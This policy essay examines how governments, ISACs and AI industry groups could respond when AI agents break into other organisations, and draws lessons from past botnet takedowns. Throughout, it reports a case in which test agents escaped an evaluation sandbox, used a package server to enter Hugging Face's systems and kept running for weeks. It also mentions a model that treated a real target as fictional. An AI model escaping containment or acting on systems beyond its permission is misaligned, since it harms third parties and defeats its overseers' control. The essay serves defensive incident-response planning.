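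The alert's advice is mostly conventional: take systems off the public internet, install updates quickly and require stronger log-ins. CISA's reason is that the tools exploit the same weaknesses as before but let attackers reach more organisations faster. The advice is good for prevention, but it doesn't help a victim find the operator or developer of an agent that has already got in.

*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected. It also lists recent cyber incidents at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, though it doesn't attribute them all to AI agents. CISA's staff would have had to handle a case like July's as well as these incidents.

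They also have fewer colleagues, because about a third of the agency's workforce left in 2025. In September, Alger (2026) reported in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* that CISA would roll back services that support critical infrastructure. Large AI developers can manage without those services, but a small hospital attacked by an agent may have no other help.

The White House has set up an AI task force, which says it will ensure the government protects Americans from AI's cybersecurity risks. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA has been absent from public discussion of the group. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure. CISA may still be contributing privately. But the arrangement leaves it unclear which part of the government is in charge,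 and a company with an urgent report shouldn't have to work that out.

Outside experts disagree about how much to expect from the government. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) quotes John Strand, who owns a security company and thinks the government should act like a weather station that tells everyone what is coming. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos wants more. If the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, he wants the fourth to hear about it in time to act, and to learn what to do first and whom to call.

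Thomas's version is closer to what agent incidents require, because a general forecast would not have told OpenAI in July that its own package server had turned up in another company's investigation. But Thomas's version would need people to read reports and make calls at night. Zurier also quotes Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens, who wants federal money for shared round-the-clock monitoring because a rural hospital may have nobody watching its alerts overnight.

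Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, similarly urged lawmakers to "shore up our institutions" in testimony to two US House subcommittees (Leiserson, 2026, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*).

### The British arrangement

Britain also divides this work between two bodies. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, acts as the national CERT. It handled 429 incidents in the year to August 2025 and classed 204 of them as nationally significant. It also runs Early Warning, a free service that uses its data to warn organisations that their networks may have been compromised. A British organisation attacked by an AI agent could therefore hear from the NCSC before noticing the attack.

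The AI Security Institute, a government research body, has the expertise that the NCSC's incident handlers may lack. It tests leading models, often before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. Its staff might recognise a model from its behaviour, and they already know people inside the companies. But the institute is not an emergency service and can't order a developer to share its logs.

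It also runs powerful agents, and a test of its own went wrong in July. Because it may have to investigate itself, victims should report attacks to a different body.

The United States could copy the useful part of this arrangement without moving any agency. CISA would take the report, and a CAISI specialist on a shared rota would help interpret the evidence and contact the developer. Britain has an advantage against state hackers because the NCSC is part of GCHQ and can draw on the intelligence agency's knowledge of foreign attackers, but this would have made no difference to OpenAI's escaped test.

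### Proposals for a dedicated AI incident body

Some researchers and legislators want governments to do more than improve their CERTs. In 2025 Alejandro Ortega proposed a compulsory national regime for incidents with deployed AI systems, modelled partly on the rules for nuclear power and aviation. Developers would notify a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency would lead containment.

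An early report would be valuable even if incomplete, because it would give the government time to warn other possible victims while the developer was still investigating. But the 24-hour reporting period would have begun on 20 July at the earliest, and OpenAI told the public the next day anyway. Rules limited to deployed systems would also not have covered the research model behind most of the attack.

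Government-led containment is the weaker half of the proposal. OpenAI's own staff took until 29 July to find every running version of that model, and officials who had never seen the company's systems would probably have been slower. Officials would be more useful outside the company, calling hosts and victims. The government should take over containment inside a developer only if the developer refuses or is unable to act.

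A 2025 study by Somani and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation, focused on how developers and governments should detect, escalate and contain emergencies in which people lose control of an AI system. Existing agencies could do much of this planning. CISA, CAISI and the developers could agree now on thresholds and contacts, and then rehearse.

Plans for a national emergency may not suit a smaller incident, though. During the weekend of 11 July, the incident was known only as an intrusion at one software company, which would not have activated an emergency plan. An ordinary CERT would have taken the case without first deciding whether it was a loss of control. Emergency planners should therefore get their early information from CERTs instead of waiting for a developer to declare a crisis.

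The case for a new body is stronger for investigating attacks. Senator Markey's September bill would create a federal board to investigate AI-driven hacks, and the bipartisan bill of November has a similar aim. The United States set up a board of this kind in 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in which officials and industry experts studied major incidents. In August 2023 it took on the review of a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service, and in April 2024 it published a report that sharply criticised Microsoft's security.

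That review took almost eight months, which is acceptable for finding causes but too slow to stop an attack. The board also had no power to demand documents, and it stopped work in January 2025 when the new administration dismissed its members. A successor would need subpoena power and a legal basis that no single department could remove.

A separate investigator would also protect the CERT's ability to collect reports. If the same agency took emergency calls and assigned blame, companies would have their lawyers handle the calls. Similarly, in aviation, air traffic controllers help a pilot in trouble and a different agency investigates the accident.

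To receive reports, match them and warn others, a new body would have to build what CERTs already have, including night staff, foreign contacts and links with hosting companies. The federal AI Action Plan of 2025, which Raunak and Cihon quoted to the NIST workshop in May, similarly calls for adding AI incident response to "existing incident response doctrine".

A separate AI hotline would also make victims choose whom to call when they may not know whether the intruder is a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent. If the victim calls the CERT while the agent's operator calls the AI body, information about the incident is again split between two offices.

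## What ISACs and AI industry groups can share

A company that hesitates to call a government agency may still warn its competitors if it trusts them to follow rules for handling the warning. Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) provide those rules. An ISAC can share one victim's experience across an industry within hours, but it has no power to stop an agent.

### From one member's report to a warning for all

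The financial industry's centre, FS-ISAC, is one of the oldest and largest. Its members operate in about 75 countries and hold more than $100 trillion in assets between them. Suppose an agent enters one of them, a mid-sized bank, with a supplier's stolen password. The bank's report becomes a warning in four steps:

1. Submission. The bank describes what it saw through a members' website, either under its own name or anonymously.
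2. Removal of identifying details. The bank or an FS-ISAC analyst takes out customers' names, the names of the bank's machines and anything else that shows who the victim is.
3. Marking. The bank gives the report a Traffic Light Protocol label.
4. Distribution. Staff at other members receive a written alert, and their security software receives the indicators in a form it can read.

The second step can destroy useful evidence. The network name of OpenAI's package server was one of the details that connected OpenAI to Hugging Face in July. An analyst who mistook it for the name of one of Hugging Face's own machines would have deleted it.

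FIRST, the international association of response teams, maintains the Traffic Light Protocol. The current version, from 2022, has five labels:

| Label | Who may see the warning | Example from an agent incident |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the people addressed | The victim's name |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | An account where the agent is still storing stolen data |
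| Amber | The same people, and clients who need to know | Addresses the agent is using |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | How the agent got in |
| Clear | Anyone | General advice after the attack |

The amber labels suit a live attack, but a bank that receives an amber warning normally needs the sender's permission to forward it to an AI developer or a cloud provider. When the intruder is an AI agent, one of those companies may be the only party able to stop it. The victim should therefore give that permission in its report.

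Software usually receives the indicators in a format called STIX. Each entry contains the pattern to look for and can include an expiry date and the sender's level of confidence. A companion standard, TAXII, lets members' systems collect new entries from the ISAC's server automatically, so a firewall can block an address before anyone has read the alert. A wrong entry spreads equally fast. In July some of the visible traffic came from a Modal customer's application, and automatic blocking would have cut that customer off from every member.

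STIX was also designed with human attackers in mind. Version 2.1, from 2021, defines a threat actor as a person, group or organisation with apparent malicious intent, which doesn't describe an agent that has escaped from a test. A sender can add custom fields for an agent and its model, but other companies' software may ignore them.

### Which groups warned about the July attack

At least one ISAC published a warning: OT-ISAC, which serves companies that run industrial equipment. Its *OpenAI Model Evaluation Leads to Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) came out on 24 July, 11 days after Hugging Face cut the agents off and eight days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Other ISACs may have warned their members privately, as they often do.

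The advisory relied on the two companies' announcements and a LinkedIn article, so it contained no private information from either company. It also contained no indicators, because neither company had published any. It was mainly useful for telling members whether they needed to act. Those that used neither Hugging Face nor autonomous agents didn't need to do anything, while Hugging Face's customers should replace their access tokens and check where they had stored them. This guidance saves time for an engineer at a power company who has read alarming headlines, but the advisory came too late to help with the attack itself.

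The Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem followed within days. On 31 August, Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial risks, issued a broader warning to the financial sector. He urged institutions and their technology suppliers to prepare for disruption at many firms at once (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*).

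### The AI-ISAC proposed in 2025

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI security. The Department of Homeland Security would set it up with the White House's cyber office and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. That scope would suit agent incidents, which easily cross industries. No single industry's ISAC would have covered all the targets of the espionage campaign that Anthropic stopped in 2025.

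In February 2026 CISA official Nick Andersen said that a draft memo on the centre was circulating among agencies and that there was no timeline. He wanted to get the design right so that industry would not feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group" later. There is no public sign that the centre had opened by early December.

The government has meanwhile started other projects that overlap with the proposed AI-ISAC. In June, an executive order in the Federal Register (2026) directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says the two are similar. But the clearinghouse is for sorting out who is scanning for software flaws, which flaws are real and which to fix first. It could have helped other users of the package server that OpenAI's agents exploited, but it was not set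 up to tell Hugging Face whose agents had broken in.

The White House announced the resulting group in mid-July (Insurance Journal, *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026), at almost the same time as Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. In October, President Trump added a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to co-ordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society (Geller, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). On 12 November, an AI task force was still discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026).

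### The Frontier Model Forum

The leading developers already have a private channel. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded in 2023, and its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information in March 2025. By May 2026 six companies were taking part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, they may share three kinds of information:

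- vulnerabilities in their models, such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain access to the models or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including hacking skill and autonomy.

The second category covers attacks on the model. A developer could probably report an escaped agent under the third category, as evidence of what its model can do, but the agreement has no category for attacks by a member's model on somebody else. The Forum's issue brief also limits how recipients may use what they learn. For incident response, they may use it to prepare plans and countermeasures in advance. According to the Forum's slides for the NIST workshop in May, it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

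The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says members have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this helped them improve their safeguards. It gives no figures.

The companies whose agents entered other organisations' systems in 2026 (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) all take part in the Forum's exchanges. They were therefore well placed to warn one another, especially since Anthropic and Google used test environments from the same supplier, Irregular. But Anthropic checked its own tests because of OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July, not because of a private warning. The Forum's exchanges are confidential, so a member may have given such a warning earlier.

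The Forum's main weakness is that it brings together the likely sources of agent incidents but few of the likely victims, and its plan to add more developers would not fix this. Amazon and Microsoft are also large hosts, which helps, but Hugging Face, Modal and JFrog were all outside the agreement. The Forum could still help a victim if it accepted a single message and passed it to all six security teams. It did something similar when Anthropic published new jailbreaks, by putting researchers at member firms in touch with each other.

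### The Open Secure AI Alliance

A second group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, formed in late July, partly in response to the attack on Hugging Face. It started with 37 members, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model saved Hugging Face*, and had more than 120 by 4 August. Its members include Hugging Face, JFrog and many security companies and hosts. Four Forum members, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are missing from the list in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, but Amazon and Microsoft belong to both groups.

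The Alliance builds and shares open security tools. According to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, these include software that restricts what an agent can reach and software that records what it did. The Alliance also lobbies governments not to restrict open-weight models, citing Hugging Face's use of one to investigate the intrusion. Several members sell or publish such models, so they have a commercial reason to argue this.

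Its most relevant project is a draft reporting system called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened the draft for comment on 4 August. Members would have to report any incident in which an AI system enters a third party's system without authorisation, as well as certain near-misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the rule that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A developer would still have to report an incident if its model treated a real target as fictional, as Anthropic's did.

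| Step under the SAFE draft | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Tell affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Tell customers about a credible exposure of data | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a confidential report | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary account, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on repairs | 90 days |

These deadlines would have changed little about the July attack. OpenAI discovered its role on Monday 20 July, so its report to SAFE would have been due that Friday, three days after it told the public. The near-miss rule could have mattered more. If OpenAI had been a member and had treated the scanning alert of 27 June as a near-miss, its report would have been due by 2 July, nine days before agents reached Hugging Face's production servers. Another developer might then have checked its own package server, and OpenAI would have had to explain in writing why the test was still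 running.

That depends on AI developers joining. OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the Alliance when it published the draft, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Without them, SAFE would receive reports mainly from victims, hosts and makers of security tools, who can describe an intrusion but usually can't explain why the agent did it.

### Small organisations outside the network

Many small organisations don't belong to an ISAC, because membership costs money and requires staff to read the alerts. The Multi-State ISAC, which serves American state and local governments, lost its federal funding in 2025 and now charges for membership. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reports that many local governments have fewer than five security staff.

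In September the Center for Internet Security (2026), which runs the Multi-State ISAC, began a pilot in which such governments use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses and decide which to fix first. The pilot gives small organisations some contact with a developer, but it is meant for prevention, and a town attacked by an agent needs an emergency number to call. With little extra work, an ISAC could help non-members by publishing a version of each serious warning under the "clear" label, which allows public sharing, as OT-ISAC did in July.

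### Free riders

Sharing benefits everyone in the group, but the company that reports bears the burden. The economists Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn argued in 2003 that without suitable incentives each firm will try to rely on the others' security spending. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders from government, industry and civil society, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among priorities for AI security, but only sixth in cost-effectiveness.

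Free riding arguably does little harm in an ordinary ISAC, as long as enough large members keep contributing. Copying a warning takes almost no effort, and fees cover the analysts' wages. A small bank that reads alerts but never sends any is still harder to break into, which also protects the banks connected to it.

That argument is less convincing for AI developers, because there are so few of them. If one of the Forum's six companies says nothing about its escaped agents, the others lose a large share of what there is to learn. A company that reports could also face legal action, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows. Anonymity would protect it less than it protects a bank among thousands of members, because only a handful of companies could have had 1,200 agents escape from a hacking test.

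*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines how nine safety-critical industries handle issues such as anonymity and near-misses. SAFE is modelled on one of them, aviation. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects confidential reports from pilots and others, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. SAFE offers no such protection. Nvidia's deputy security chief, Julien Soriano, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people want to share, but he was describing an alliance whose members were mostly not the companies at risk of being sued over the 2026 incidents.

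Protection from penalties would be a fair exchange for reporting near-misses that nobody outside the organisation has noticed. It would be harder to justify for a break-in with a victim, and the aviation system does not protect pilots who report accidents.

### Antitrust

Competitors who meet regularly to exchange information may also be tempted to fix prices or agree on when to release products. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. The 2015 Act goes further and exempts such sharing for as long as the Act is in force. The Forum also tries to limit the risk of collusion by restricting what its members share and how they may use it.

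The remaining risk comes from joint decisions. Anthropic could tell the other developers about the fault in Irregular's test environments, because each could then decide for itself what to do. But if all six agreed to stop buying from Irregular, a court might treat that as a boycott. A developer can also warn competitors that a model can break out of a sandbox without telling them when it will go on sale, which is not safety information.

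Companies also want legal protection when they discuss incidents with government officials. The Department of Homeland Security used to provide a forum where they could do this without much fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the forum's replacement, ANCHOR-CI, lacks those protections. Health-ISAC's chief security officer, Errol Weiss, wants the government to address the legal risks that keep companies silent. Explicitly protecting warnings about a live attack would address much of this concern without also protecting commercial discussions.

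### What to put in a warning about an agent

Lists of addresses and files have always gone out of date, and agents make this happen faster. According to Fortune, most of the 17,600 actions the agents took in July failed, and Hugging Face was struck by "the speed at which failed paths can be replaced". If an agent moved to a new address every hour, and a warning took three hours to get from the victim to other members' firewalls, the firewalls would block an address the agent had already left.

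In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked indicators of an attack by how hard they are for the attacker to replace. File fingerprints and network addresses are easy to replace, tools are harder, and working habits are hardest. An agent that can write a new tool in minutes makes tools easier to replace, so a warning should give more space to the agent's behaviour, its goals and the weakness that let it in.

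| Part of the warning | Example | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses and file names | A relay the agent used | Hours for blocking, months for searching old logs |
| Behaviour | A data-processing job starts running download tools | Until the agent works differently |
| Goal | The agent looks for material about one benchmark | As long as it has the same task |
| Weakness | Access tokens left in public files | Until each member fixes it |
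| Contact | The developer's or host's emergency line | Until the incident is over |

Old addresses are still worth sharing because organisations can use them to check whether the same intruder has already visited. The storage account and hostname revealed the link between OpenAI and Hugging Face a week after the attack had ended.

Members will find a description of an agent's behaviour harder to use than a network address. OT-ISAC's advisory lists signs such as unusual traffic through a package server, and large numbers of automated actions with repeated retries. A company's own programming agents may produce the second pattern every day, so each member has to know what is normal on its network before the warning helps. SAFE's draft proposes publishing detection rules and tests that members can run directly, which would save small teams from writing their own. Attackers and agents with internet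 access can also read published rules, so any that would help an intruder avoid detection should carry an amber label while the attack continues.

The attacking agents' goal may be the most useful detail to share. OpenAI's agents were looking for information about ExploitGym, and few organisations were likely to be running that benchmark with agents capable of such an attack. If Hugging Face had recognised the goal from the files the agents opened, a warning to AI developers could have named the benchmark, and OpenAI would have had good reason to check its own tests.

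## What coordinated botnet takedowns teach

A warning helps other organisations protect themselves, but it doesn't stop an agent that is running at several companies. In the hospital example, three hosts had to act together, and their abuse procedures didn't provide for that. Police, companies and researchers have faced a similar problem for years in fighting botnets, which are networks of infected computers that one party controls remotely without their owners' knowledge. A takedown is a planned operation that cuts the controllers off from those computers.

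### How a takedown works

In the simplest kind of botnet, each infected computer regularly asks a control server for instructions. It often finds the server through a domain name, such as example.com. An organisation called a registry keeps the master list of names for each ending, such as .com or .de, and can change where a name leads. Responders can therefore go after the servers, the names or both:

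1. Map the control servers. Analysts take the malware apart and watch which servers infected computers contact. Microsoft's *New action to combat ransomware ahead of U.S. elections* (2020) describes how the company analysed about 61,000 samples of one botnet's malware to find the exact addresses. Analysts also look for backup channels.
2. Obtain legal authority in each country. Police need a local warrant to seize a server, whereas an American court order can redirect every .com name because the registry is American. Courts usually hear these requests in secret, since a controller who learns of one can move.
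3. Seize or redirect everything on the same day. Police remove servers, hosts disable addresses, and registries point the domain names at a server that the responders run, called a sinkhole. The infected computers keep asking for instructions but no longer reach the criminals.
4. Notify the owners. The sinkhole records the internet address of each computer that contacts it. Internet providers match the addresses to customers, and national CERTs pass lists to their counterparts abroad.
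5. Watch for a return. The controllers may rent new servers, switch to a backup channel or start infecting machines again.

The third step takes control away from the criminals but leaves the malware in place, so the last two steps can go on for years.

### Conficker (2009)

Conficker was a worm that spread from November 2008 through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed weeks earlier. Each day, its early versions used a formula to generate 250 new domain names, where they looked for instructions. Anyone who worked out the formula could calculate the names and register them before the worm's author did.

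The Conficker Working Group, a voluntary coalition, did this without a court order or a government mandate. Microsoft, several registries and security researchers formed its core at a conference in February 2009. ICANN, the organisation that co-ordinates the domain name system, waived its fees. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 members.

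The author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, using the country-code endings of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the registries to help. Most agreed, but a few said local rules prevented them from helping, and one accused ICANN of threatening it.

Members think their biggest success was keeping the author from regaining control, which they mostly did. But in March they missed two or three domain names (the review gives both figures), and some infected computers used them to fetch the new version. That version could also pass updates directly between infected computers, and on 8 April the author used this channel to install other malware, including fake security software.

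The group did much worse at cleaning up infected computers. In *Testimony of Paul Vixie* (2014), Vixie, who helped to run the group's data collection, put the number of infected computers at over ten million by mid-2009. When the Rendon Group wrote its review a year later, at least five million were still infected and nobody had identified the malware's author.

### Coreflood (2011)

The Coreflood botnet recorded people's keystrokes and used them to steal from their bank accounts. According to the US Department of Justice, it had infected more than two million computers in nearly a decade. In April 2011 the department and the FBI seized five control servers and 29 domain names, using warrants and a restraining order from a federal court in Connecticut.

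The court let the government run substitute servers that sent a stop command to the Coreflood malware on each infected computer in the United States, because the malware would have kept recording if the original servers had only been seized. Coreflood started again whenever a computer restarted, then requested instructions and received the same command. Owners could opt out. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) explains that this worked because Coreflood was old and did not check who was sending its commands, whereas many newer botnets do.

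*Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011), filed by U.S. prosecutors, reports that after ten days, requests from infected computers had fallen by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% abroad, where computers received no stop command. The FBI had also notified more victims in the United States, so the difference doesn't show how much the command achieved. The experience of one hospital network, where Coreflood had infected about 2,000 of 14,000 computers, is more convincing. Because the malware had stopped running, staff could investigate instead of rushing to stop the loss of data.

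The FBI was more cautious about removing the malware and did so only with written consent. By June it had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to computers belonging to 24 victims, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2011). It then wanted to switch off its substitute server because monitoring it took too much staff time, even though the malware would start running again on computers still infected. The FBI kept the domain names, so the criminals still couldn't reach those computers.

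### GameOver Zeus (2014)

GameOver Zeus stole more than $100 million, mostly through people's online banking. It was much harder to attack because it had no single control server. Infected computers passed commands to one another, and selected ones acted as relays to the criminals. If that failed, the malware checked 1,000 backup domain names a week for instructions.

The FBI led the operation with police from more than ten countries and over a dozen companies, under civil and criminal orders from a federal court in Pittsburgh. Its agents came across the botnet in June 2012, and after deciding to attack it, they took more than a year to prepare. Motherboard's *How the FBI Took Down the Botnet* describes a team of around ten technical experts and weekly conference calls. Ukrainian police seized and copied control servers on 7 May 2014, according to Lincoln Daily News, and the takeover began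 on 30 May.

The FBI inserted its own machines into the network, internet providers handed over the relays, and registries redirected the backup names. A participant told Krebs on Security (2014) that earlier attempts had failed partly because researchers did not know about the relays. Elliott Peterson, the FBI's lead agent, said the botnet's leader noticed within an hour and fought for four or five hours to regain control. One of Krebs's anonymous sources, however, was surprised that the criminals did not fight back. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but in both the criminals failed to regain control.

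Researchers had estimated that the botnet contained 500,000 to a million computers. The Associated Press (2014) reported that government lawyers told the court they had freed 350,000. Of the operations described here, this one had the best-organised clean-up. The FBI sent the victims' addresses to US-CERT, the American national CERT at the time, which passed them to other countries' CERTs and to companies, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. The Shadowserver Foundation (2014), a non-profit, offered free nightly reports to internet providers, hosts and CERTs.

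The Department of Justice told the court that infections had fallen by 31% by July. Peterson put the number at about 30,000 a year later, down from about 300,000. The leader stayed free, and a new version of the malware appeared within weeks but never grew to the size of the original.

### No-IP (2014)

A month after the GameOver Zeus operation, Microsoft tried, largely on its own, to disrupt two families of malware that criminals controlled through a service called No-IP. The service lets people give a fixed name to a home computer or security camera whose internet address keeps changing. Microsoft had detected the malware about 7.4 million times in the previous year.

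On 30 June 2014, Microsoft used an order from a federal court in Nevada to take over 23 of No-IP's domains. Microsoft planned to block the malicious names and pass on all other requests, but its servers failed to answer many of those requests. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) says that nearly five million names stopped working and that the sites and devices of 1.8 million customers became unreachable. Microsoft had complained about some 20,000 names, and No-IP told Krebs on Security (2014) that only a little over 2,000 of them were still active.

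Microsoft had told the court that No-IP had consistently failed to prevent abuse. No-IP replied that Microsoft had never reported the problem, and that No-IP first heard from Microsoft when someone knocked on its chief executive's door that morning. Microsoft returned the domains within three days, but the last customers waited nearly a week to get back online, according to Lemos (2014), in *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*. The two companies agreed to disable the malicious names permanently. In No-IP's *Vitalwerks and Microsoft Reach Settlement*, a joint statement, Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not knowingly been involved in the abuse.

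### TrickBot (2020)

By October 2020 the TrickBot botnet had infected more than a million devices, and criminals were using it to spread ransomware. Microsoft feared an attack on the coming US election. Bajak (2020) reported in *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet* that the company obtained an order from a federal court in Virginia on 6 October and announced its operation against the botnet six days later.

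FS-ISAC joined Microsoft's lawsuit as a co-plaintiff because TrickBot also stole from banks' customers. The case shows that an ISAC can help its members ask a court to act. Microsoft also argued that TrickBot misused its copyrighted code. More countries have copyright laws than computer crime laws, so this argument could help in places where a hacking claim would not.

The order let Microsoft and its partners disable the servers' addresses and block TrickBot's operators from renting new servers. The operators still tried to replace the ones they lost, so the partners had to keep disabling more. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reported that the company had eliminated 94% of the botnet's critical infrastructure by 18 October. CyberScoop's *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption* put this at 120 of 128 servers and reported that a Pentagon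 hacking unit was attacking the botnet in the same weeks.

TrickBot survived in a weakened form until its operators abandoned it in early 2022. Before then, it helped to revive another botnet.

### Emotet (2021)

The Emotet botnet infected computers through email attachments, and its operators sold access to other criminals. German police began investigating it in 2018. In January 2021 they and police from seven other countries, including the Netherlands, Ukraine and the United States, took over its servers. Europol and its judicial counterpart, Eurojust, co-ordinated the operation. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected computers over the previous ten months.

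The police used Emotet's servers to send the infected computers an update. It cut them off from the criminals at once but didn't remove the malware until 25 April, which gave owners three months to look for anything else that Emotet had installed. Nobody asked each owner for consent, although the FBI had done so with Coreflood. The FBI stressed that foreign officers had sent the update from servers in their own countries.

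Emotet returned in November 2021, less than ten months after the takedown, when computers infected with TrickBot began installing a new version. By the following March it had infected about 130,000 machines, far fewer than before the takedown. Removing the malware had forced the criminals to rebuild almost from nothing, but most of them were free to do so, and they could start from the computers TrickBot had already infected.

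### Lumma (2025)

The operation against Lumma in May 2025 is the most instructive recent case, because the criminals recovered even though responders reacted within a day. Lumma was a password-stealing program that its developers rented to other criminals. It relied on control servers, as a botnet does, but often did not remain on a computer after stealing data from it.

Microsoft counted 394,000 Windows computers infected with the Lumma malware in two months. It used an order from a federal court in Georgia to seize or block about 2,300 domain names, while Europol and a Japanese cybercrime centre helped suspend servers in their regions. The US Justice Department seized two domains that Lumma's customers used to log in. Lumma's developers announced three replacements the next day, and the department seized those a day later.

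The security company Trend Micro found that by July Lumma was attacking about as many accounts as before. Its developers had moved some of their operation to a Russian host that was less likely to co-operate.

### Who convenes a takedown, and how trust develops

Microsoft or a police force led all these operations except Conficker, where Microsoft was one of several organisers. No national CERT or ISAC led any of them. CERTs were most useful for passing on victims' addresses.

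The organisations that led the takedowns had either a broad view of the botnet or the legal power to attack it, and they found partners for whatever they lacked. Microsoft could see infections across millions of Windows computers but needed a court's authorisation and the hosting companies' cooperation. An AI developer that notices an attack running through its service is in a similar position, but it can close the accounts involved before asking anyone for help.

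Vixie calls successful takedowns "handshake deals", in which people shared sensitive plans without a contract because they already trusted each other. Many core members of the Conficker response had worked together before. One told the Rendon Group that 80 to 90% of the names would probably be the same in any similar effort. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* also describes trust as critical.

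Relying on personal contacts has drawbacks. One Conficker researcher stayed outside the official group for more than a month, and another said nobody had invited them. When the group expanded, its main mailing list grew to at least 300 people, and members worried that the worm's author might be reading it. The group then split into smaller teams, and most members wished it had done so sooner. They also recommended paying two or three people to keep track of tasks, because volunteers with full-time jobs had made mistakes and burned out.

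The US government contributed little as an institution, although individual officials kept in touch with the group. One member described the government's role as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". CISA did not yet exist, and later operations show that the FBI, at least, learned to work with such groups.

The circle of trust would need new members to handle an agent incident. Security staff at AI developers may already know the security staff at large hosts, but the researchers who can stop a test or interpret a transcript probably don't.

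### Why everyone has to act at once

A botnet controller who loses one channel can use another to repair the damage. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) calls GameOver Zeus a botnet with "numerous layers of infrastructure", and the takedown team had to attack the direct connections, the relays and the backup domain names together. Participants who spoke to Krebs said attacking the direct connections would have been pointless without also attacking the backup domain names.

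Defenders missed only two or three domain names, and that was enough for Conficker to upgrade itself. The TrickBot takedown shows that a team can partly make up for an incomplete first strike if it keeps working for weeks.

OpenAI made a comparable mistake in July 2026, when it repaired its package server but soon resumed its tests. This was like seizing a botnet's control server but leaving its controllers free. It could easily have avoided the mistake because it was running the agents itself.

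### How bystanders get hurt

Criminals often use the same services as honest customers, so a seizure can affect both. In the No-IP case, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, calculated that 99.6% of the names affected by the court order were innocent. Holding the hearing in secret increases this risk. The judge heard only Microsoft's account, and No-IP, which could have corrected it, did not know about the hearing. EFF accepts that there may have been good reason to hide the hearing from the criminals, but says there was none to hide it from No-IP.

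It also objects that the order claimed to bind the registries, which had no part in the dispute. Hosts could raise the same objection to an order against an agent.

The takedown of the DNS Changer botnet in 2011 shows how to avoid such damage. The criminals had made at least 600,000 computers depend on their servers to find websites, so shutting the servers down would have cut those computers off from most of the internet. A court appointed a non-profit to run replacement servers, and Vixie set them up. The non-profit recorded only what it needed to trace each victim and did not log which websites people looked up.

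Even careful operations can affect uninvolved organisations by coincidence. Conficker's formula produced a domain name that belonged to Southwest Airlines, and millions of infected computers would have contacted that domain on 13 March 2009. The airline redirected it to one of the group's sinkholes in time. The group wrongly shut down a few legitimate websites, but restored them quickly when their owners complained.

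Vixie told senators that acting alone had usually ended in "catastrophe". He spoke two weeks after the No-IP seizure and had spent years building coalitions, so he may have overstated the danger. But No-IP could have told Microsoft how much traffic to expect, so a phone call would probably have prevented most of the harm.

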